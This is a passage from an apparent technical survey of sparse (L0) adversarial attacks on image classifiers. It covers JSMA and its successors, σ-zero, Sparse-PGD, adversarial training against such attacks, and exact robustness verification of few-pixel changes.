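The maximal weighted attack changed only two more features than Carlini and Wagner's attack, succeeded slightly more often, and took under two hours instead of three days. The time saved is worth the extra changes for an attacker or tester who has to process many small images. Carlini and Wagner's attack still gives a tighter upper bound, on average, on the minimum number of changes.

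The fivefold speed-up of the non-targeted attack is harder to attribute to the weighted score. Based on the success rates and averages, the attack needed about 14 iterations per image with the original score and about 11 with the weighted score, which would make it only about 1.3 times faster. The rest of the speed-up probably comes from differences in the code, since Combey and colleagues had to write their own version of Wiyatno and Xu's attacks.

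They also found a case in which the maximal attack did worse than the simpler non-targeted attack. On a small substitute network for traffic signs, they changed exactly 1% of the features. With logits, the maximal attack fooled the network on 37% of images and the non-targeted attack on 65.9%. With probabilities, the rates were 77.0% and 75.3%. Logits of unlikely classes can also have steep derivatives, so a search over 43 classes may use its changes to raise the logit of a class far below the top one. The weighted score helped little, reaching 40.7% with logits.

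In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the saliency map and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 192 of them for the L0 distance. All were non-targeted, so they adapted the JSMA map to work without a target. They also let it either increase or decrease features. On MNIST, JSMA had to change 17% of the features to bring the network's accuracy below 1%, while the best combination needed 10%.

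Sheatsley and colleagues attribute JSMA's poor result to its saliency map. Replacing the map with DeepFool's rule, or using the gradient alone, almost always gave a better attack. DeepFool's rule compares the current class only with the nearest other class, which fits Combey and colleagues' view that irrelevant classes distort the original score. New maps should therefore have to outperform a plain gradient as well as the 2015 map.

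### Removing the search over pairs

Combey and colleagues acknowledge that none of these scores makes JSMA practical on large images. Gao, Xu and colleagues replaced the Jacobian with two gradients in *FastJSMA* (2025). The attack is non-targeted, but the attacker tries several candidate classes in turn and stops at the first success.

To get each gradient, the attacker invents a label for the network's output $f(x)$ and computes the gradient of the loss against it. For the suppression gradient, $g^-$, the label equals the output except that the current class is 1 lower and the candidate class is $\sqrt{N}$ higher, where $N$ is the number of classes. For the excitation gradient, $g^+$, the current class is 1 lower and every other class 1 higher. With a squared-error loss, for instance, the two gradients are proportional to

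$$g^- \propto \nabla f_y - \sqrt{N}\,\nabla f_c, \qquad g^+ \propto \nabla f_y - \sum_{j \neq y} \nabla f_j$$

where $y$ is the current class and $c$ the candidate. Each takes one backward pass, however many classes there are. The attacker then adds them:

$$G = \frac{g^+}{\text{mean}\,|g^+|} + N\,\frac{g^-}{\text{mean}\,|g^-|}$$

and changes the pixels with the strongest values in $G$.

The sum removes the quadratic complexity because each pixel has its own value, so the attacker can rank pixels individually, as in Carlini and Wagner's repaired JSMA. Gao and colleagues estimate the complexity of JSMA to be on the order of $M^2 N$ for $M$ pixels, and that of FastJSMA to be $M\sqrt{N}$, because the attacker tries about $\sqrt{N}$ candidates.

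They tested the attack on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, allowing 8 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Times are per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 0.003 ms | 15.31% | 0.003 ms |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms | 45.30% | 0.75 ms |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 ms | 43.87% | 61.2 ms |
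| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 ms | 49.78% | 51.1 ms |

FastJSMA matched the success rate of non-targeted JSMA while running 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA succeeded more often than either, beating FastJSMA by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues report no average number of changed features because every attack had a fixed limit on the pixels it could change. These results therefore don't show whether FastJSMA gets closer to the minimum number of changes.

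Trying many classes also hides some of the loss caused by the approximation. With one candidate class, FastJSMA succeeded on only 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images, well below non-targeted JSMA. Gao and colleagues reached 43.98% by allowing ten attempts, more than the roughly three given by $\sqrt{10}$.

The attack also seems to no longer recompute the gradients between changes. Raising the limit from 2 pixels to 50 increased the running time by less than a third, which would hardly be possible if the attack computed new gradients for each pixel. If so, it chooses the later pixels using gradients computed before the earlier ones were changed.

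Both gradients helped on CIFAR-10, where the success rate fell to 35.75% with suppression alone and 30.66% with excitation alone. But on ImageNet, the factor $N$ gives suppression a thousand times the weight of excitation, so the excitation gradient can have very little influence on the ranking.

A faster baseline would make the comparison fairer. Gao and colleagues define JSMA's map on probabilities, which lets an attacker find the best non-targeted pair exactly, from a single gradient and one pass through the pixels. Much of the speed-up could therefore come without approximation. The comparison also omits a plain gradient ranking, which other recent attacks use. *GreedyPixel* (2025), for example, orders pixels by the gradient of a loss based on logits.

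On ImageNet, non-targeted and Weighted JSMA ran out of memory, so the only baseline was changing random pixels. FastJSMA took about 8 milliseconds per image and succeeded on 54.89% of images by changing 196 pixels, compared with 2.97% for random changes. Those 196 pixels are 0.39% of the image, not the 0.78% the paper gives. Carlini and Wagner's much slower L0 attack had needed only 48 pixels on average on a different ImageNet network.

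## Sparse attacks by optimisation and training against them

JSMA and most of its successors change one or two features at a time and never undo a change. An attacker can instead optimise the whole perturbation at once, so features can enter and leave it during the search. The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so later attacks substitute a distance that has one, trim the perturbation after each step, search by random trial and error, or approximate L0 with a smooth function.

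### Early substitutes for the count

In SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced in 2019, the attacker takes a flat estimate of the class boundary, as in DeepFool, and looks for the perturbation with the smallest L1 distance that crosses it. Such perturbations tend to be sparse, but the attacker can't set the number of changed features. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, report that SparseFool does far worse once they trim its perturbations to a fixed number of pixels.

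Croce and Hein published two L0 attacks in the same year. The first, PGD0, is projected gradient descent with a limit of $k$ pixels. After each gradient step, the attacker keeps the $k$ largest changes and resets the rest. This can undo most of the step, and the search easily gets stuck. The second, CornerSearch, needs no gradients. The attacker tries many one-pixel changes, ranks them by their effect on the output and tests combinations of the best ones, which takes thousands of queries per image. According to Zhong and Liu, a single run on larger images takes nearly a week on one graphics processor.

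Sparse-RS (2022), from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search. The attacker changes a set of $k$ pixels, swaps some of them for others at random, and keeps the new set if it brings the network closer to an error. It uses only the network's outputs, yet it beats gradient attacks on some defended networks.

### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

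$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With a small $\sigma$, each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. Its derivative is $2\sigma\delta_i/(\delta_i^2+\sigma)^2$, which measures how strongly the function pulls a changed feature back to its original value. For the default $\sigma = 0.001$:

| Change to the feature | True count | Smooth count | Pull towards zero |
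|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.02 |

The gradient of a squared L2 penalty grows with the size of the change, so the penalty shrinks large changes but leaves many small ones. The smooth count instead removes small changes and has almost no effect on large ones.

The attacker then minimises

$$\max\left(Z_y - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j,\; 0\right) + \mathbf{1}[C(x+\delta) = y] + \frac{1}{n}\hat\ell_0(\delta)$$

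The first term is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The second adds 1 while the network still classifies the input correctly. Since the last term is always below 1, every successful perturbation scores lower than every unsuccessful one, so the attacker doesn't need the search Carlini and Wagner used to find a constant that balances the terms. The added 1 has no gradient, so it doesn't guide the search. Instead, the first term becomes flat at zero as soon as the network errs, which leaves only the smooth count to reduce.

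Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that its largest entry has size 1.
2. Move every feature against the gradient, using a step size that starts at 1 and shrinks over time, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
3. Reset every feature whose total change is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise $\tau$ slightly if the network now misclassifies the input, and lower it slightly if not.
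5. Save the perturbation if it works and changes fewer features than the best one so far.

The first iteration closely resembles a saliency map. The smooth count has no gradient at $\delta = 0$, so only the gradient of the lead determines this step. A feature passes the threshold if its gradient is at least 30% of the largest one and it has room to move by 0.3. Unlike in JSMA, the attacker can later drop such a feature or add one that failed the threshold in the first iteration.

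Cinà and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, and the median was also 32 with rescaling kept but the threshold fixed at 0.3. Without rescaling the gradient, the median was 65, and without rescaling or adjusting the threshold, it was 505. With the smooth count alone, it was 3,004. So the trimming in step 3 makes the perturbation sparse, and adjusting the threshold matters little if the attacker rescales the gradient. Every version they tested included the smooth count, so the experiment doesn't show how much it adds to the trimming.

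### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu separate which pixels to change from how to change them. They write the perturbation as a product, $\delta = p \odot m$. The magnitudes $p$ contain a proposed change for every colour value in the image. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each pixel the attacker will change and a 0 for the rest, with at most $k$ ones. A pixel counts once, however many of its three colour values change.

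The magnitudes are the easy part. Each only has to stay within its legal range, so the attacker can use sign steps, as under an L∞ limit. The mask is harder because it contains only zeros and ones. The attacker therefore gives every pixel a continuous score $s_i$, sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ highest scores, and adjusts the scores using

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \phi'(s_i) \sum_c p_{ic}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_{ic}}$$

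where $c$ runs over the pixel's colour values and $\phi$ is the sigmoid function. The sum is the familiar linear estimate of the gain, gradient times change, for the change that the attacker currently proposes. The formula is approximate because it ignores the step of selecting the top $k$ scores, which has no useful derivative.

This design creates two problems. First, a change in the scores has no effect until it changes which $k$ scores are highest. If $k = 1$ and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.9, the mask stays the same until the second overtakes the first. When the mask hasn't changed for three iterations, the attacker resets all the scores at random. Second, pixels outside the mask don't affect the output, so their proposed changes never improve. Zhong and Liu also run a second version of the attack, which replaces the mask with $\phi(s_i)$ when computing the gradient for $p$.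 This updates every pixel's proposed change, including those of pixels outside the mask.

By itself, splitting the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask made the attack weaker. On a network trained against L1 attacks, PGD0 without restarts reduced accuracy to 49.4% when it could change 20 pixels, while the split version reduced it only to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and then adding the random resets lowered it to 18.1%.

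### The smallest change or a fixed budget

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, meaning that it looks for the fewest changes that work on each input. JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack have the same aim. Sparse-PGD, PGD0 and Sparse-RS are fixed-budget attacks. The attacker chooses $k$ beforehand and tries to cause an error with at most $k$ changes.

An attacker can estimate the average minimum perturbation by averaging the numbers of changes that a minimum-norm attack finds. A fixed-budget attack gives only the share of inputs that survive its budget of $k$ changes. The average minimum perturbation is the sum of these shares over all values of $k$, so an attacker could also estimate it by running the fixed-budget attack at many budgets.

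Testing only a few budgets gives a rough estimate of the sum. Cinà and colleagues ran the second version of Sparse-PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks. The network classified about 87% of images correctly without any attack, 63.8% after 24 changes, 29.9% after 50 and 1.9% after 100. If a larger budget never makes the attack less successful, the sum over the first 100 values of $k$ is between 24 and 52. The 1.9% of images still classified correctly after 100 changes would add an unknown amount.

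In the benchmark *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues use the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For L0, this area is the average minimum perturbation as found by the attack, with zeros for the images that the network already gets wrong. To score an attack, they compare its area $A$ with the area $A^*$ for the best result on each image from any attack:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

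Here $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks fool the network on every image. Suppose $\rho$ is 90%, $\varepsilon_0$ is 100 features, the best combined area is 30 and one attack's area is 40. That attack's optimality is (90 − 40)/(90 − 30), or 83%. The benchmark also saves the best adversarial sample an attack finds during its run, since many implementations return only the last one.

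### Comparing attacks on the same networks

The σ-zero experiments cover 18 networks, with up to 1,000 iterations per attack. The main minimum-norm rivals work in different ways. The folded Gaussian attack adds random noise to selected features. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes inexpensive gradient steps and supports several distances. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, then follows the class boundary back towards the original image. The table gives the median number of changed colour values, with the average seconds per image in brackets:

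| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L1-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded Gaussian | 11 (0.2) | 51 (0.3) | 14 (1.2) | 66 (34) |
| FMN | 7 (0.6) | 52 (0.2) | 12 (0.7) | 58 (4.3) |
| Brendel–Bethge | 7 (4.6) | 34 (5.3) | 7 (232) | 31 (178) |
| σ-zero | 5 (0.7) | 32 (0.4) | 5 (1.2) | 23 (5.7) |

With no limit on the number of changes, every attack in the table except the folded Gaussian attack succeeded on all images, and that one succeeded on at least 95%. It is therefore more useful to compare the attacks by perturbation size and running time. The Brendel–Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero in perturbation size, but it took nearly 200 times as long as σ-zero on the ordinary ImageNet network.

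These medians also depend on how many iterations the attack runs. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, but its median rose from 32 to 43 on the L1-trained network and from 5 to 10 on the ordinary ImageNet network. The Brendel–Bethge attack, also with 100 iterations, had a lower median than σ-zero on the L1-trained network (37).

σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons with fixed-budget attacks. In the remaining comparison, on another L1-trained network, Sparse-PGD succeeded slightly more often. With 5,000 iterations, Sparse-RS also had a higher success rate than σ-zero on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 24 changes (82.9% versus 80.9%). These experiments counted each colour value separately, whereas Zhong and Liu had designed Sparse-PGD to change whole pixels.

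All of these results come from σ-zero's developers. They add that σ-zero easily beat the other L0 attacks in *AttackBench* and came very close to the best combined result. Three of the developers also worked on *AttackBench*, and the combined result includes σ-zero's perturbations. An attack that supplies most of the best results will score close to 100%, even if all the attacks are far from the true minimum.

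SparseFool's results can depend heavily on the code and settings used. Cinà and colleagues tested it on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that the median number of values it changed was 3,072, which is every value in the image. With 50 or fewer changed values, it fooled the network on only 11% of images. Zhong and Liu limited it to 20 pixels, or 60 colour values, and it reduced a different ordinary network's accuracy from 93.9% to 17.5%. The different networks and slightly different budgets could hardly explain such a large gap.

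The transformer in the table, XCiT-S12, had the highest median of the six ImageNet networks, with 24 changed values enough to cause an error on half of the images. A transformer compares parts of the image with one another instead of relying mainly on small local filters, and σ-zero worked on it without modification. The other networks differed in training as well as design, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the transformer design made XCiT-S12 harder to fool.

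The median number of changes needed to fool a network can rank networks in the wrong order, because every image misclassified before the attack counts as zero changes. One L∞-trained ImageNet network had a median of 3, against 5 for the ordinary network, but it also classified fewer images correctly before an attack (about 63%, against 77%). After up to 50 changes, it still classified 12.6% of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified only 4.1% correctly. On two other L∞-trained networks the median was 0 for every attack, so it could not be used to compare them.

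σ-zero accepts any wrong class, as do the attacks it competed with. An attacker could aim it at a target class by replacing the lead in the first term with the target's deficit, but the published medians describe only the easiest error on each image.

### Adding adversarial samples to the training data

Papernot and colleagues tried a simple defence against JSMA in 2015, adding 18,000 crafted samples to the network's training data. JSMA's success rate then fell by 7.2% and its average distortion rose by 37.5%. Applied to the main experiment's 97.1% success rate and 32 changed pixels, these changes would mean that about 90% of attempts still succeeded, with an average of about 44 changed pixels.

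The higher distortion is encouraging, but it applies to one greedy attack, which may just have become worse at finding nearby adversarial samples. Training on a fixed set of samples may also replace the weaknesses they exploited with new ones, because it changes the network's weights.

Modern adversarial training deals with this by attacking the current network at every update. It looks for weights that solve

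$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, an attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The attack has to be fast because it runs thousands of times, and strong because the network learns to resist only the perturbations the attack finds.

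### Training against L0 attacks

Zhong and Liu developed Sparse-PGD partly for speed. Sparse-RS does poorly with fewer than about 100 iterations, and training with 20 iterations of it gave almost no robustness, whereas Sparse-PGD works well enough with 20. They used Sparse-PGD in ordinary adversarial training and in TRADES, a variant that trains on the original images while penalising differences between the outputs for original and perturbed images.

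To test the networks, they built Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as correct only if it survives all three. The results on CIFAR-10, with up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels changed, were:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L∞ (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
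| L2 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD0 | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| PGD0, with TRADES | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, with TRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The best network kept almost 62% accuracy under attack and lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training with Sparse-PGD lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 9 points and gave much less robustness. The drop was smaller on photographs of traffic signs, where a network trained with Sparse-PGD classified 99.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary network. The network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 85.4% accuracy with 600 changed pixels in images of 224 by 224.

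Training with a larger budget than the attacker's also helped. The best results on CIFAR-10 came from training with six times the test budget, or 120 pixels for a test budget of 20.

The two networks trained with PGD0 show the danger of training against a weak attack. They kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy against PGD0 itself, but only 2.4% and 4.5% against Sparse-AutoAttack. They had learned to resist PGD0 but had almost no defence against other ways of changing 20 pixels.

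The best network has a milder form of the same problem. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left it with accuracies of 84.6% and 81.7%, but Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, left only 61.8%. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, which Zhong and Liu acknowledge occurs here. They attribute it to the L0 budget, because cutting the perturbation back to $k$ pixels often takes it far from the direction of the gradient. Sparse-RS was still finding new adversarial samples when it reached its limit of 10,000 iterations.

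This network's true accuracy under the best possible attack must therefore be below 61.7%, but how far below is unknown. The σ-zero experiments included no network trained against L0 attacks. Certified defences avoid this uncertainty by proving a bound, which adversarial training does not do.

### Why one step is not enough

Running twenty attack iterations for every training update takes a lot of computation. Under an L∞ limit, researchers can often train with a single attack step, although the network sometimes learns to resist only single-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried single-step training with Sparse-PGD. Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES.

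The network that fell to zero classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly but 90.4% of the images altered by the single-step attack, so the perturbations were helping it. In L∞ and L2 training, this failure usually occurs because the single step goes too far, and a shorter step in the same direction would still fool the network. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling the L0 perturbations down. Accuracy never fell below about 69%, so overshooting alone did not explain the failure. The attack was choosing the wrong pixels, which random starting points and adjusted step sizes do not correct.

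They also explain why this kind of training is unstable. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst perturbations of the same image for two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Under smoothness assumptions about the network, the gradients that training uses for the two sets can differ by at most

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

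where the $L$ terms are constants of the network. The first part vanishes as the two sets of weights come together, but the second may not. A tiny update can make a completely different group of pixels the best ones to attack, and the training gradient may then jump.

The possible size of the jump depends on the budget. For CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues list typical training budgets of 360 colour values for L0, 24 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. The straight-line distance between two perturbations within these limits can reach about 27, 7, 1 and 3.5, respectively. The L0 figure is the largest because two perturbations can change separate groups of 360 values across their whole range. These are worst cases, but accuracy on unaltered images did swing up and down throughout the training runs. Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss with softened labels and a TRADES-style objective, which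 they report narrows the gap between single-step and multi-step training.

### Whether other kinds of training carry over

Training against L1, L2 or L∞ attacks gives some protection against L0 attacks, but not much at 20 pixels, partly because the changes can be much larger than those in training. Changing 20 pixels can move 60 colour values by up to 1 each, which gives distances of up to 60 in L1, 7.7 in L2 and 1 in L∞. The networks in the table were trained with limits of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 respectively, so the test changes could be up to 5 times the training limit in L1, 15 times in L2 and 32 times in L∞.

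When the attack could change only 10 pixels, the best network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 71.6% accuracy, the L1-trained networks 43 to 46%, the L2-trained ones 31 to 44%, the L∞-trained ones 23 to 25%, and an ordinary network 0.5%. One of the L2-trained networks is an attractive compromise at this budget, with 43.1% accuracy under attack and 95.2% without it, but its accuracy under attack fell to 10.2% at 20 pixels.

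On CIFAR-10, the σ-zero attack needed to change a median of 5 colour values per image to fool an ordinary network, 10 to 15 for seven networks with L2 or L∞ defences, and 20 and 32 for the two L1-trained networks. The L1-trained networks were the hardest to fool, but changing about 1% of an image's colour values still fooled them on half of the images.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, are more optimistic and conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on adversarial samples, each made with a distance measure chosen at random between L1 and L2. They then attacked each network just strongly enough to cut its accuracy to a third. After the training, attacks with measures close to L1 had to change a larger share of the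 pixels, and on some networks almost all of them.

However, their experiment doesn't measure the minimum number of changes. An L1 limit restricts the total size of the changes, so an attack can still make small changes to many pixels if they help. On the same networks, the attack designed for L1 usually changed more pixels than a general attack with nearly the same limit, set to a distance just above L1. Zhong and Liu's tests are better evidence because they limited the number of pixels directly. In those tests, changing 20 pixels was enough to fool the L1-trained networks on most images.

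Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show how loosely L1 attacks depend on sparsity. They kept the L1 limit but also capped the change to each colour value, which forces the attacker to spread the perturbation out. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's original success. The largest change typically fell by 80%, while the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. (This number is the squared L1 distance divided by the squared L2 distance, so ten equal changes count as 10.)

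On an ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same L1 distance. The median effective number of changed values was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. An L1 attack can therefore succeed by making thousands of faint changes, and resisting such attacks is a different task from resisting one that completely alters 20 pixels.

A cap of 32/255 even raised one attack's success rate on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 63.5% to 78.8%. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed adversarial samples that its constraints allowed.

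Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. On an L1-trained network, one attack kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255, although it had succeeded on fewer than 9% of images without the cap. On XCiT-S12 transformers trained against L∞ attacks, the same attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This is plausible because L∞ training prepares a network for many small changes but not for a few large ones. A second L1 attack on the same transformers tolerated caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the need for large changes depended partly on the attack.

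## Exact minima and proven lower bounds

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum number of changed features. To find the minimum, researchers also have to prove that no smaller set of changes works. For a linear classifier, this takes little more than sorting a list. No known fast method works for every multilayer network, so researchers either check the possible changes in large groups or build a different classifier that is easier to analyse.

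### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier gives the current class a higher score than some other class. The current class's lead, the difference between the two scores, has the form $w \cdot x + b$. Changing feature $i$ can reduce the lead by at most

$$c_i = |w_i|\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is again the distance the feature can still move in the direction that helps the attacker. On a deep network such products are only estimates. The weights of a linear classifier never change, so here they are exact, and the effect of changing several features is the sum of their separate effects.

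Changing $k$ features therefore reduces the lead by at most the sum of the $k$ largest values of $c_i$. The minimum number of changes is the smallest $k$ for which this sum exceeds the lead.

Take five features with values between 0 and 1, and a lead of 3.6. Sorted by how much each can reduce the lead, they are:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Best move | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −2 | up to 1 | 1.6 |
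| B | 0.5 | 3 | down to 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.0 | −1 | up to 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | down to 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.9 | −4 | up to 1 | 0.4 |

Changing A and B reduces the lead by 3.1, which isn't enough to change the label, and no other pair reduces it more. Changing C as well brings the total reduction to 4.1 and changes the label, so the exact minimum is three features.

An attacker who could only raise features, as in the original JSMA, would reduce the lead by at most 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.0 and never change the label, even though three changes are enough when the attacker can also lower features.

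With more than two classes, the calculation must be repeated for each wrong class, and the smallest result is the exact untargeted minimum. The result for a particular target class is only a lower bound on the targeted minimum, because the target's score must exceed the score of every other class, not just the current one.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that the sorting method is correct for yes/no features. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives the same rule for features with any range of values, and for a colour pixel it adds up the reductions from the three colour values.

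### Why several layers make the problem hard

Barceló and colleagues call the general problem "minimum change required". Given a classifier, an input made of 0s and 1s, and a number $k$, the question is whether flipping at most $k$ features can change the label. A computer can answer this quickly for linear classifiers and decision trees. Each path through a tree tests certain features, so the computer counts the flips needed to reach each leaf with a different label and takes the smallest count.

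The problem is NP-complete for multilayer networks. The proof uses ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$, and a graph problem called Vertex Cover. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and Vertex Cover asks whether some set of at most $k$ points touches every line.

Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any graph into a ReLU network with one feature per point. An input represents a set of points, and each feature is 1 if its point is in the set and 0 otherwise. For these inputs, $\max(0, 1 - a)$ computes "not $a$", and $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ computes "$a$ and $b$". Together they can compute "$a$ or $b$", which tests whether the set contains at least one end of a line. The network combines the tests for all the lines, so it outputs 1 only if the set touches every line.

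When every feature starts at 0, the set is empty and the output is 0. The minimum number of flips needed to change the output to 1 is the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line. That number is two for a triangle and one for a single point joined to a hundred others, since the central point touches every line. A fast method for finding the minimum change in any network would therefore also solve Vertex Cover quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

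This result is about the worst case. The proof uses networks built to encode difficult graphs, and a network trained on digits might be much easier to analyse. The problem is NP-hard even with a few layers. In a finer analysis for small $k$, Barceló and colleagues also found that depth adds to the difficulty. Under an unproven assumption about complexity classes, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

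*Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that finding the fewest features to change is NP-hard even for a linear classifier when the altered input must also pass a second linear classifier, which tests whether it resembles ordinary data. Each change affects both classifiers' scores, so sorting the features by their effect on one score is no longer enough.

The "hardness metric" of the defensive distillation paper is the size of the minimum perturbation for one sample. Computational hardness instead describes how the time needed to find that minimum grows with the size of the problem. For example, a linear classifier could need 500 changes that a computer would find by sorting, while a deep network could need only five, but proving that four are not enough could take hours.

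### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verifiers can still determine whether changing a few pixels can alter a small network's label. To prove that no change to four pixels alters the label of an MNIST digit, a verifier has to rule out $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ sets of pixels, each with infinitely many possible values. The number of sets rises to $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ for five pixels and $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ for six.

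*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone, a verifier from 2023, made this manageable. If no change to a particular block of 34 pixels alters the label, then no change to any four of them does either. One successful check on the block therefore covers 46,376 sets of four pixels. The verifier needs enough blocks that every set of four pixels in the image lies inside at least one.

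A small case with seven pixels and two changes shows how this works. There are 21 pairs of pixels, but seven blocks of three cover them all:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

To check a block, the verifier replaces the bent function of each ReLU neuron with straight lines above and below it. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the current class's true lead. If this function stays above zero for every change to the block, none of those changes can alter the label. Otherwise, either the label can change or the approximation is too loose, so the verifier splits the block into smaller ones and checks those. Once a block has only as many pixels as the attacker may change, the verifier uses a slower, exact solver.

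Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but the approximation fails on them more often. CoVerD, the 2024 successor to Calzone, estimates the best compromise from random samples. For one digit and four changed pixels, it could start with 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks averaging 34. Checks succeeded on about 66% of 41-pixel blocks and about 94% of 34-pixel blocks, so CoVerD chose the smaller blocks. It finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, after 659,326 checks. Checking every four-pixel set separately would have taken about 24,000 times as many. None of CoVerD's checks required the exact solver.

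For images that turned out to be robust, Shapira and colleagues found that CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone with four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast with five. CoVerD also completed some proofs for six pixels within 42 minutes.

The early verifiers lost some precision because they checked each block as if all 34 pixels could change at once, although the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen corrected this with the rule for linear classifiers. The verifier's lower bound on the lead is a linear function, so its exact minimum depends on the four largest reductions in the block.

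They illustrate the difference with a network that has three inputs between −1 and 1. One of its neurons computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 7x_3$, which is 3.95 for the chosen input. Changing $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone can reduce this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55 respectively. The lowest possible value is −12 if all three inputs can change, but −10.6 if only two can. Using the tighter bounds on every neuron raises the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

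The correction made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests. The rule was rarely enough without dividing the pixels into blocks. On one CIFAR-10 network, exact verification showed that 61 of 70 correctly classified images were robust to every change of a single pixel, but the bounds alone, applied to the whole image, could not prove this for any of them.

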